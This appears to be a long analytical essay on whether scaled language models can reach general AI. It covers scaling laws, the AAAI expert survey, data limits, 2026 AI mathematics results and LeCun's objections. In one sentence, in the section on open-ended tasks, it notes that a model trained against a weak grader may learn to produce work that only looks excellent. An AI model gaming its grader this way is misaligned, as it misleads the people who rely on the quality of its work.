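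Models trained on images and sound are harder to classify. Developers commonly encode images and audio into the same sequence as text, and one network processes the whole sequence. If most of what the model learns comes from predicting text, it is a language model that also handles images and sound. A model trained mostly on video would not be a language model, even if it had the same architecture and predicted video one token at a time.

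LeCun holds a more restrictive version of the broad-only position. The February paper groups language models with their multimodal relatives because both generate their output piece by piece. "Pixels are not state," it argues, meaning that a system should predict a compact description of a scene and not every detail of its appearance. If a video model that predicts tokens became general AI, the narrow thesis would be false and the broad-only position would be true, but LeCun would still have been wrong about what was needed.

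A text diffusion model learns from the same documents as an ordinary language model but doesn't write from left to right. In one common design, training hides some of the tokens in a passage, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write, it starts with a fully hidden passage and fills it in over several rounds. It should count as a language model even though this isn't strictly next-token prediction, and the narrow thesis shouldn't be judged false if a diffusion model is the one that reaches general AI. The main dispute is over whether predicting text teaches a network enough, and a diffusion model tests that just as well. One reservation is that some objections, including one in the February paper, are specifically about errors that build up as a model generates one token after another. A critic who relies on those could fairly say that diffusion had removed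 the problem.

Robot controllers come in at least two kinds. In one, a language model writes a plan, such as "open the drawer, then take out the cup", and a separate controller moves the arm. A March 2025 report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), notes good work on adapting language models to generate such plans. But if the controller learned its movements by trial and error in a simulator, the robot's dexterity doesn't support the narrow thesis. In the other kind, developers take a pretrained language model, usually one that also handles images, and train it further on recordings of robots until it outputs movements directly. By the removal test, such a robot is a success for language models if the text pretraining lets it cope with objects and instructions missing from the recordings, but not if it would work about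 as well without that pretraining. Either result is a side issue if general AI means cognitive work, but it would bear directly on LeCun's reply to Wilson.

Last, a transformer trained as a JEPA uses the same type of network as a language model but has a different objective. It isn't a language model, even if it's trained on text, because it predicts latent representations rather than tokens. If it became general AI, the broad-only position would be right. The hardest case to classify is a single network trained on both objectives at once, with a penalty for poor latent predictions added to the usual next-token loss. The only fair way to divide the credit would be to retrain the network without each objective in turn and compare how much ability it lost. If both were essential, the narrow thesis as dated here would be false, because latent prediction isn't among the additions it allows, though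 its supporters would have been right about a good deal.

### When a wider definition makes the narrow thesis unfalsifiable

Each of these decisions could go the other way, and supporters of the narrow thesis will be tempted to make them after the result is known. If "language model" came to mean any transformer, a successful JEPA could count as one. If it meant any network that accepts instructions in words, nearly every useful system would qualify. If the list of additions had no date, the narrow thesis could cover the same systems as the broad one. Calling language models one kind of world model to settle the argument has a similar effect, because a success for either would then count as a success for both.

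Critics can do the reverse and say that any language model improved by reinforcement learning or tools is no longer really a language model. By that standard, only pure text predictors like those of 2020 count as language models, and nothing that happens can refute the broad-only position.

The thesis stays testable as long as its supporters can name in advance a plausible system whose success would prove them wrong. For the thesis as dated here, there are several such systems. The narrow thesis is false if no affordable language model reaches general AI without continual updates to its weights, without pretraining mainly on video, or without latent prediction as a main objective. A supporter who finds one of these conditions too strict can propose a wider version, provided they do it now. The wider version will be more probable, for the same reason that the broad thesis is more probable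 than the narrow one, but less informative.

### What the AAAI survey measured

A survey for AAAI's 2025 report shows how much confusion loose wording can cause. AAAI surveyed 475 people, about 20 per cent of them students. Of the 475, 67 per cent were affiliated mainly with universities and 19 per cent with corporate research. The result that made the news, from the report's chapter on general AI, was that 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield general AI.

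The phrase covers every current approach and doesn't mention language models. Read naturally, it includes video prediction and game-playing agents. ELLIS Alicante, reproducing part of an El País article, kept the reference to current approaches. Fortune kept it too, but used the figure to support LeCun's remark about language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* went further and said the 76 per cent had been judging "the scaling up of large language models". The Decoder named language models in its headline, but its text discussed the shortcomings of current AI architectures in general.

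Other accounts widened the claim instead, so the same survey was used as evidence against both the narrow and the broad thesis. Brodsky wrote in *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, that most of the researchers believed "deep learning alone" isn't enough. Scientific American reported that AAAI had asked whether neural networks alone would be enough and that the vast majority had said no.

Replacing "current approaches" with "language models" is the smaller mistake. Language models are one of the current approaches, so a consistent respondent who thought scaling all of them was unlikely to work would think scaling language models alone was at least as unlikely to work. But the substitution hides that these respondents also doubted the alternatives that already existed. The meaning of their answers also depends on what they thought "scaling up" included in late 2024 or early 2025, when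 reasoning models were new. Live Science treats reasoning models as a promising way forward after scaling. A respondent who saw them that way could have answered "unlikely" and still have viewed the narrow thesis favorably as it stands in December 2026.

Replacing the phrase with "deep learning alone" isn't justified, because a person can doubt that scaling up current methods will work and still expect a new kind of neural network to succeed. LeCun, for example, could have answered "very unlikely" without giving up anything he believes about deep learning.

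Scientific American's version has some basis elsewhere in the survey. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning. Of these, 61.8 per cent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. This is better evidence of doubt about the broad thesis than the 76 per cent is, but only about 160 people, a third of the sample, gave this answer, and the question was about reasoning rather than general AI. The 76 per cent probably also describes only those who chose to answer the questions on general AI, though Live Science applies it to all 475 respondents.

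Some of the experts involved have doubts that extend beyond language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organize the report, told Live Science that current approaches all train "large feedforward circuits", in which information flows in one direction from input to output. He argues that such circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, so they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps. His example is that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs, which aren't language models. The objection applies to only part of the broad thesis, because gradient descent can also train networks with loops, and a reasoning model feeds its own output back into its input thousands of times before it answers.

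Even with perfect wording, "unlikely" is hard to interpret, because one respondent may have meant 30 per cent and another 3 per cent. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare. A more useful survey would specify a target, a budget and a date, and ask for three probabilities that add up to 100 per cent: that language models with listed additions will be enough, that only some other neural network will be enough, and that no neural network will be enough.

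## The argument that scaled language models are enough

The usual argument for the narrow thesis has four premises:

1. A language model's loss falls by a predictable amount as developers add parameters, data and computation.
2. As the loss falls, the model becomes more capable in general, and not just a better mimic of text.
3. Additions already in use, such as reinforcement learning and tools, will close the gaps that remain.
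4. Developers will not run out of text, computation or anything else the method needs before they get there.

If each of the four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming that the ones above it hold, the chance that all four are true is 41 per cent. The thesis could still be true if the argument failed, for instance because reinforcement learning produced most of the models' capability and the loss hardly mattered. The evidence for the premises is very uneven, and the most striking evidence from 2026 all comes from mathematics.

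### How loss falls with scale

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, its data and its training computation grow. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

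L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, averaged over tokens, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can be sure how a sentence that starts "Her favourite colour is" will end. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a finite network. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as the network grows. B and b do the same for finite data.

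Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. With those constants, the formula gives the following losses for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and for an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite data | Total, including 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
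| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took roughly the same computation to train. Gopher was too large for the amount of text it learned from, and Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters, did better. The imaginary larger model would take a hundred times as much computation as Chinchilla and lower the loss by only 0.12. Chinchilla gives the correct next token a probability of 14.4 per cent, as a geometric mean. The larger model would give it 16.3 per cent, and no model could exceed 18.5 per cent on the same text.

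The constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, reanalysed the data and put E, the floor on the loss, at about 1.82. That change in the floor is about as large as the fall in loss from a hundredfold increase in computation, but the general shape of the curve stayed the same. Of the four premises, the predictable fall in loss has the best support, provided that developers keep the same kind of network, data and training method as they scale up.

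### From lower loss to general ability

The formula does not include ability, but Gwern expected ability to improve too, because further gains in prediction would come to depend on knowledge and reasoning. A small drop in loss could hide a large gain in ability. Suppose one token in 200 can be predicted only by following an argument, and the probability a model assigns to those tokens rises from 5 to 95 per cent. The average loss would fall by only 0.015. But slightly better guesses about names and dates could produce the same drop, so the loss alone can't show that a model has learned to reason.

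Tests of ability have to settle that, and their results mostly support the premise. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on an exam covering 57 subjects, though its predicted loss was only 0.06 lower. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, claims more broadly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI gets predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as computation and training tasks increase. The restriction to measurable skills is important because some skills are hard to measure.

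Progress in mathematics has been rapid and is easy to measure. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because of the revision, but it is unlikely to explain much of a difference that large.

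Lower pretraining loss also probably does not explain most of the rise in FrontierMath scores. The International AI Safety Report noted that recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from computation at answer time. The rise is therefore better evidence that these additions work than that lower loss is enough.

### What kind of system produced the mathematics of 2026

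A result supports the narrow thesis only if a language model produced it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets that condition. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) identifies Claude as a large language model. Three months earlier, an unreleased research version of Claude had written a paper on a related problem, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

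Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Lean is a symbolic program, not a neural network, but the narrow thesis allows tools.

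Alpöge says that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude supplied much of the technical argument near the end, including steps that astonished him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a contrast that Konstantin Kakaes drew in *Quanta Magazine* between this work, which Alpöge guided expertly for months, and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which its model produced from a single prompt each.

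The October results are the more informative of the two about what language models can do unaided. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). If each result settled one problem, the model succeeded on a little over 9 per cent. Although a calculator would be expected to do better, that rate would be very high for a mathematician, considering that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

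OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the October announcement, calls the system an "internal frontier model" but doesn't describe its design or training, so classifying it takes some inference. OpenAI measured the model's computation in hours of ChatGPT Pro, published summaries of its reasoning, and wants to release it to scientists, all of which fits a general-purpose reasoning model much better than a specialized theorem prover. The announcement also links the model to the Navier–Stokes result of September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal system showed that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time.

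However, OpenAI got that earlier result after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It set its agents to work on every open problem, which at the time included the Riemann hypothesis, and they solved Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's own coding tool. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt after news of their work had reached it, and that it didn't answer a question about whether their sessions had been used in training. Even a rumour that a problem is solvable helps people decide where to use computation.

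In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that a four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, with no creases in the correspondence. The model constructed spaces that match it continuously but not smoothly. OpenAI published six papers, and Lean accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). One of the two routes to the result was checked in Lean. The other follows a research programme that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop, as Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*. The model therefore used existing human ideas to reach a conclusion that their inventors hadn't reached. Most good mathematicians work that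 way too, so this takes little away from the result.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and regards AI as a threat to human survival, points out that people had for decades singled out the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign. This counters the objection that companies publicize whichever famous problems happen to suit AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. In remarks quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". This is one of the strongest current statements of the premise about known additions, although it covers only things that can be tested, and Yudkowsky himself wishes it were false.

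### Is it still scaling?

Kaplan, whose curves did much to inspire the narrow thesis, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

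Algorithmic progress means getting more out of the same computation, for example with a better network design, cleaner data or a more efficient training method. It changes the constants in the scaling formula. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress makes computation about six times as effective each year. At that rate, a little over two and a half years of research would have the same effect as the hundredfold increase in computation that separates Chinchilla from the imaginary larger model.

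The narrow thesis has a strong and a weak form. On the strong form, developers could reach general AI by adding computation and data, without changing today's methods. On the weak form, they must keep improving the methods, but the resulting system is still a language model. Kaplan's evidence supports the weak form and removes the main reason for believing the strong one, which was that scaling had produced most of the progress so far. It doesn't refute the strong form, because no laboratory has tested it by freezing its methods, and models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations leave plenty of room to scale.

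The weak form mostly still fits the narrow thesis as dated here. Claude would still be a language model if it were trained with a better optimizer or used a transformer that handled long inputs with less compute. A model whose weights were continually updated as it worked would not fit the thesis, even if developers got there gradually. "Algorithmic progress" covers both kinds of improvement, so a steady rate of progress doesn't by itself show that future gains will stay within the thesis.

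The weak form is also harder to forecast. Anyone who knows a scaling curve's constants can extend it, at least for a while, but researchers may stop making discoveries. The usual reply is that they have kept making them for more than a decade and now have more computation for experiments. Kaplan himself calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His view is therefore close to Gwern's weak scaling hypothesis, in which computation mainly helps researchers find the right algorithms. However, recent improvements have nearly all gone into one general method rather than separate modules. AI also does a growing share of the research, which could sustain the discoveries even if human researchers slow down.

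### Whether text will run out

Developers have increased the amount of text they train models on much faster than people write new text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

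Kaplan's figure makes the shortage look less urgent. Hoffmann and colleagues found that computation is used most efficiently at about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have about 900 billion parameters and learn from 18 trillion tokens, or 6 per cent of the 300-trillion-token stock. Using the whole stock would take about 270 times as much computation. In practice, developers often train smaller models on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, had nearly 700 tokens per parameter. These developers will run short of text sooner, but they can use fewer tokens per parameter if text becomes scarcer than computation.

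Developers can stretch the supply of training data in other ways. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on fresh text. Developers also generate synthetic text, which is safest when it can be checked, for example by running tests on generated code. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts at problems become training data, so the limit is the supply of good problems rather than documents.

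By Hoffmann's formula, training on 300 trillion tokens would reduce the loss from finite data to about 0.04, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. This extrapolates the fit a long way, so the exact figure deserves little trust. If the estimate is even roughly right, a large enough network could come close to the loss floor using text that already exists. If that network still fell short of general AI, more text of the same kind would hardly help, and the premise that lower loss brings general ability would be wrong.

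### Tasks with no answer to check

The most serious objection to the argument is that language models have improved unevenly across kinds of task. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research.

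The way developers train language models gives a good reason to expect such a gap. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a check that is easy to run and hard to game. Proofs and programs with thorough tests have one, but there is no comparable check for whether a company should enter a new market, whether a lesson suits a particular class or whether a research question is worth five years of work. The known additions ought to work best in mathematics, so success there is fairly weak evidence of how well they will work on these other tasks. Such tasks make up a large part of cognitive work, and a system that remained far behind people at them wouldn't be general AI, even if it excelled at mathematics.

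The gap appears even within mathematics. Lean can establish that Alpöge's proof is correct, but it can't explain the proof, and no proof checker can test whether an explanation suits its reader. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, as Torres reports. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, written with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. OpenAI has promised to improve the citations and exposition in its future papers.

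But Rubinstein had that draft two days after the announcement, and without the models it would surely have taken far longer. The models are evidently useful for open-ended work, though they are much worse at it than at work where a computer can check the answer.

Supporters of the narrow thesis reply that developers can turn open-ended tasks into checkable ones by breaking a large judgement into smaller questions with known answers, or by waiting to see how a decision turns out. This will work for a lot of office tasks, but waiting is slow, and many decisions happen only once. Supporters also say that people or other models can grade the work, as they already do. But a model trained against a weak grader may learn to write a business plan that only looks excellent.

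The most promising reply is that skills transfer. A model that has practised on millions of checkable problems may have learned to notice its mistakes, abandon a bad approach and try another, which is useful in nearly every task. A growing gap between performance in mathematics and on open-ended tasks doesn't rule this out, because both can improve at different rates. The narrow thesis only requires open-ended performance to reach the human level eventually, even if it lags behind mathematics. But the gap suggests that transfer is partial so far, and nobody has a curve like Hoffmann's to predict how much to expect.

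Yudkowsky's remark suggests a way around the problem, because he includes making AI better at making AI among the things that can be tested. If he is right, language models could remain mediocre at open-ended work and still find a method that does it well. The narrow thesis would then be true in the automated-research sense, whatever kind of system the successor was.

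## LeCun's argument that language models are not enough

LeCun would roughly expect a gap between mathematics and open-ended work. He thinks language models will stay useful for proofs and programs but will never acquire common sense or learn to plan, however much text they learn from. In April 2026 he told an audience that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in it was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His four main reasons are that predicting tokens doesn't suit video, that language models don't search for answers, that text carries too little information about the world, and that errors build up as a model writes. Some of these reasons have held up much better than others since he first gave them.

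### A critic who accepts the broad thesis

LeCun's proposed alternative to language models still uses deep learning. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), posted on the review site OpenReview, proposes an architecture in which every module is differentiable. This means a computer can calculate how a small change in any module's output would change the final score, which is what gradient descent requires.

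The design uses these slopes for planning as well as for learning. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the results, and a cost module rates those results with a single number. The system then adjusts the actions in the direction that lowers that number, much as training adjusts weights. When the plan stops improving, the system carries out the first action and plans again.

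The basic drives in the cost module are hard-wired rather than learned, and the paper allows other kinds of search where choices are discrete, such as left or right at a fork. The design still fits the broad thesis, because the modules that have to understand the world are neural networks trained by gradient descent. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by a Google executive, LeCun says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. He also says this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs, so he may hold the broad thesis without expecting prosaic AGI in Christiano's sense.

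LeCun's proposal also includes a configurator, a module that is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals. He acknowledges that he can't say how it would learn to do this, and for that reason calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal. Language-model agents already break tasks into subgoals by writing a list, though not always well. In 2022 LeCun was comparing existing systems with one that nobody had built, but this doesn't refute his objections to language models.

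### Predicting words and predicting video

One of the paper's two reasons why scaling is not enough concerns tokens. A language model can express uncertainty about the next token because it chooses from a finite list. K2-Horizon, for example, assigns a probability to each of the 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary. But a video has too many possible next frames to list. Even a greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible versions.

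Most of the detail in a video is also unpredictable. LeCun gave Gamble an example in *AI for the Real World*, a June 2026 interview by an investor in LeCun's company, AMI Labs. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. A system therefore cannot learn to predict every pixel. LeCun would instead train it to predict an abstract representation that leaves out the unpredictable details, as a JEPA does. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume while ignoring where each molecule is.

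The number of possible frames doesn't prove that models can't predict video, though. There are about 10¹⁰⁸ possible answers of 20 tokens, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. Developers can do the same with video by cutting each frame into small squares and encoding each square as a token. If a frame takes 256 tokens and there are 24 frames a second, a million hours of video comes to about 22 trillion tokens. Training on that many is expensive but feasible, since K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model was trained on as many.

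Unpredictable detail makes learning less efficient but doesn't prevent it. By Hoffmann's formula, 87 per cent of Chinchilla's loss came from unpredictability in the text that no model could have eliminated, yet Chinchilla learned a great deal. Once a network has learned to spread its probability over all the ways the pen might fall, the remaining error doesn't push its weights in any consistent direction.

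Experiments are needed to show how wasteful it is to predict pixels, and LeCun has tried it. He told Gamble that he had worked on learning from video for over 15 years and essentially failed for the first ten because he was trying to predict pixels. Video generators have improved enormously since then. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, an account of his July 2026 talk at a Paris conference, summarizes his view that these generators get around the problem by inventing plausible details. That is a weakness if the goal is one correct forecast, but a planner could still make some use of several plausible futures.

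Even if LeCun is right about video, the narrow thesis could still be true. General AI as defined here must be able to do nearly all cognitive work, and a system might do that without predicting video, unless the work depends on knowledge that text can't supply.

### Reasoning without search

The paper's other reason is that language models are capable of "very limited forms of reasoning". They lack abstract latent variables, which are quantities a system can't observe directly but can vary to try out different interpretations. For example, people can see a line drawing of a cube as viewed from above or from below, and a system with a variable for the viewpoint could consider both. The paper argues that without such variables, a model can't explore several interpretations or search for the best way to reach a goal, and that giving it a new goal on the spot is "essentially impossible".

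This objection has become less convincing. People now routinely give an agent its goal in a sentence, and a chain of thought lets a model consider several interpretations in words, as in the riddle about the coffee bean.

Mathematics provides stronger evidence. In early August 2026, OpenAI reported solutions to ten important open problems in mathematics and the theory of computation. One result concerned Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before a certain pattern becomes unavoidable. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he hadn't necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime. He adds that language models can find proofs of difficult statements as well as counterexamples. Gowers did not think they were better than all people at all aspects of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would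 have let them produce far more results. Two months later, OpenAI released 377 results.

LeCun replies that the systems that reason by search are no longer "pure" language models. He told Manyika that they generate many candidate sequences and use a second network to choose the best, which he considers a very primitive kind of search. He thinks real search should take place in a continuous representation, not in language. But the narrow thesis already allows long chains of thought and repeated attempts, so showing that a pure text predictor can't search doesn't count against it. Reasoning models can also try an approach, detect that it fails and backtrack within a single chain of thought, without a second network.

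LeCun also told Gamble that chain-of-thought is a "very, very inefficient" way of approaching reasoning. He may be right, and inefficiency matters because the narrow thesis assumes an affordable budget. But OpenAI's October results show that, at least in mathematics, chain-of-thought is affordable even if it is inefficient.

LeCun also complains that agents act without being able to predict the consequences. At Brown he said that "almost none of those systems" could predict them, and two months later he told Gamble that language models were "completely incapable" of it. The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with cases where a coding agent correctly predicts, before running a test, that a change will break it. It is less clear how far such predictions extend beyond software.

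### The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours

LeCun begins his paper by asking how an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Machine-learning systems were still far less reliable than people, even after training on huge amounts of expert driving and millions of simulated trials. He attributes this difference to the world model the teenager already has. Someone who has never driven knows roughly what will happen to a car that takes a bend too fast, but a system trained by reinforcement learning may need thousands of trials to find out.

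The teenager has had about 16 years of practice at seeing and moving before the first driving lesson. LeCun's point is that the lessons can be short because of this earlier learning, which came mostly from watching. A language model also acquires most of its background knowledge before it practises any particular task, so the disagreement is over whether text can provide the right background.

The example also shows a problem with deep learning in general, not just language models, because the inefficient driving systems of 2022 learned from cameras and simulators. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they needed far more than 20 hours of practice. At the Paris conference, LeCun still cited the lack of cars that can drive themselves anywhere, in all conditions.

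LeCun rejects "Reward Is Enough" out of the same concern about efficiency. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from the environment, and the agent doesn't know how it is determined. The agent therefore can't calculate which change to its actions would increase the reward, and has to estimate this from many attempts. Each attempt also teaches it very little. A reward that indicates only success or failure carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took hours, whereas learning which of 250,624 equally likely tokens came next would provide about 18 bits. LeCun concludes that a system should learn most of what it knows by predicting observations, with reward playing a relatively minor role.

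This is a good argument against training a large network from random weights by reward alone. It has little force against language models, because developers train them first by prediction and later by reward, much as LeCun recommends. His remaining objection is to what the models predict.

### Comparing a child's eyes with a training corpus

LeCun's best-known argument about text is a sum. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 November, gives a recent version. A large language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet, and each token takes about three bytes to store:

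25 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 75 trillion bytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The optic nerves have about a million fibres per eye, and LeCun allows one byte per second for each fibre, which makes two million bytes per second:

57.6 million seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes

A language model is trained on roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text. LeCun told Gamble that a person would need about 400,000 years to read that much, yet a small child takes in as much data by sight alone. LeCun concludes that training on text will never produce human-level AI.

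LeCun's conclusion doesn't follow from his calculation. If the child and the language model receive equal amounts of data, the model's problem would have to be the kind of data, not the amount. The figures are also very rough. In early 2024 LeCun assumed ten bytes per second for each optic nerve fibre and estimated that the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the largest language models. Since then, he has lowered his estimate for the child, and the training corpora have grown.

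Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, especially for a child looking at the same bedroom wall. Text is redundant too, but less so. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to about 2.8 bits per token, compared with the 24 bits that LeCun counts for storage. Redundancy is useful up to a point, because a system can learn only from patterns that repeat, but a child learns very little from looking at the same wall for the thousandth hour.

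People who are blind from birth are a more direct problem for the argument, because they develop general intelligence while receiving almost none of these 10¹⁴ bytes. Their example shows that the volume of visual data can't be what matters most, though it doesn't show that text alone is enough, since they can still touch, hear and act on things.

The remaining argument is the 2022 paper's claim that much common-sense knowledge "is not represented in any text" because people get it from interacting with the physical world. It is more serious than the sum, and LeCun once gave a specific example of it.

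### The object on the table

In January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast, LeCun described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move with the table. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so no language model would ever learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". GPT-4, released in March 2023, correctly answered what would happen to the object.

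A model can learn a fact from text that never states it. LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the rule down, but many texts mention drinks on trays, luggage on trains and plates on ships in rough seas, and a network predicts such passages better if its weights encode what the objects do.

LeCun now explains such successes differently. According to Gamble's summary, he thinks language models look smarter over time because they become more familiar with the kinds of questions people ask. LeCun told Manyika that developers can train a model on common questions, but there will always be unusual ones for which it suddenly "looks totally stupid". It is reasonable to suspect that a model has already seen any famous example, including this one, since the question and its answer soon spread across the internet. But if LeCun could explain every correct answer this way, no result could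 count against him. The fair test is a question whose answer nobody has published. Language models have passed that test in research mathematics by producing new proofs, which they couldn't have memorized.

Some physical knowledge, such as how tightly to hold an egg, is probably very hard to get from text. But much of this knowledge is motor skill, which the working definition of general AI leaves out.

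### Whether errors compound

LeCun has also argued that a language model is bound to go wrong if it writes for long enough. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. As aiscroll's *The Man Who Raised $1 Billion* summarizes the argument, an answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being correct. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is 0.004 per cent, or about one in 23,000. Reasoning models often write much more than 1,000 tokens, so if this calculation applied to them, their answers would almost never be correct.

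The formula assumes that every token is equally risky, that errors are independent and that no error can be repaired. LeCun has himself called independence a strong assumption. Many tokens carry hardly any risk, because there are several good ways to word a sentence. The most important assumption is the one about repair. If the model notices and fixes a fraction *c* of its errors, *e* in the formula becomes *e*(1 − *c*), which makes a large difference:

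| Errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Repair makes much longer answers possible, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with length. An outside checker can prevent this decline. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of error. A system that checks only the finished result, and starts again whenever it is wrong, needs about 23 million steps on average. A system that checks each step and repeats any that fail needs about 1,010 steps.

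Alpöge and Claude's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much correcting errors matters. Without any correction, Claude would have needed an error rate below one in 25 million lines for even a 50 per cent chance of getting every line right. It almost certainly isn't that accurate, but it didn't have to be, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. The proof therefore shows that mistakes needn't accumulate, though it isn't evidence that a language model can write millions of lines without making one.

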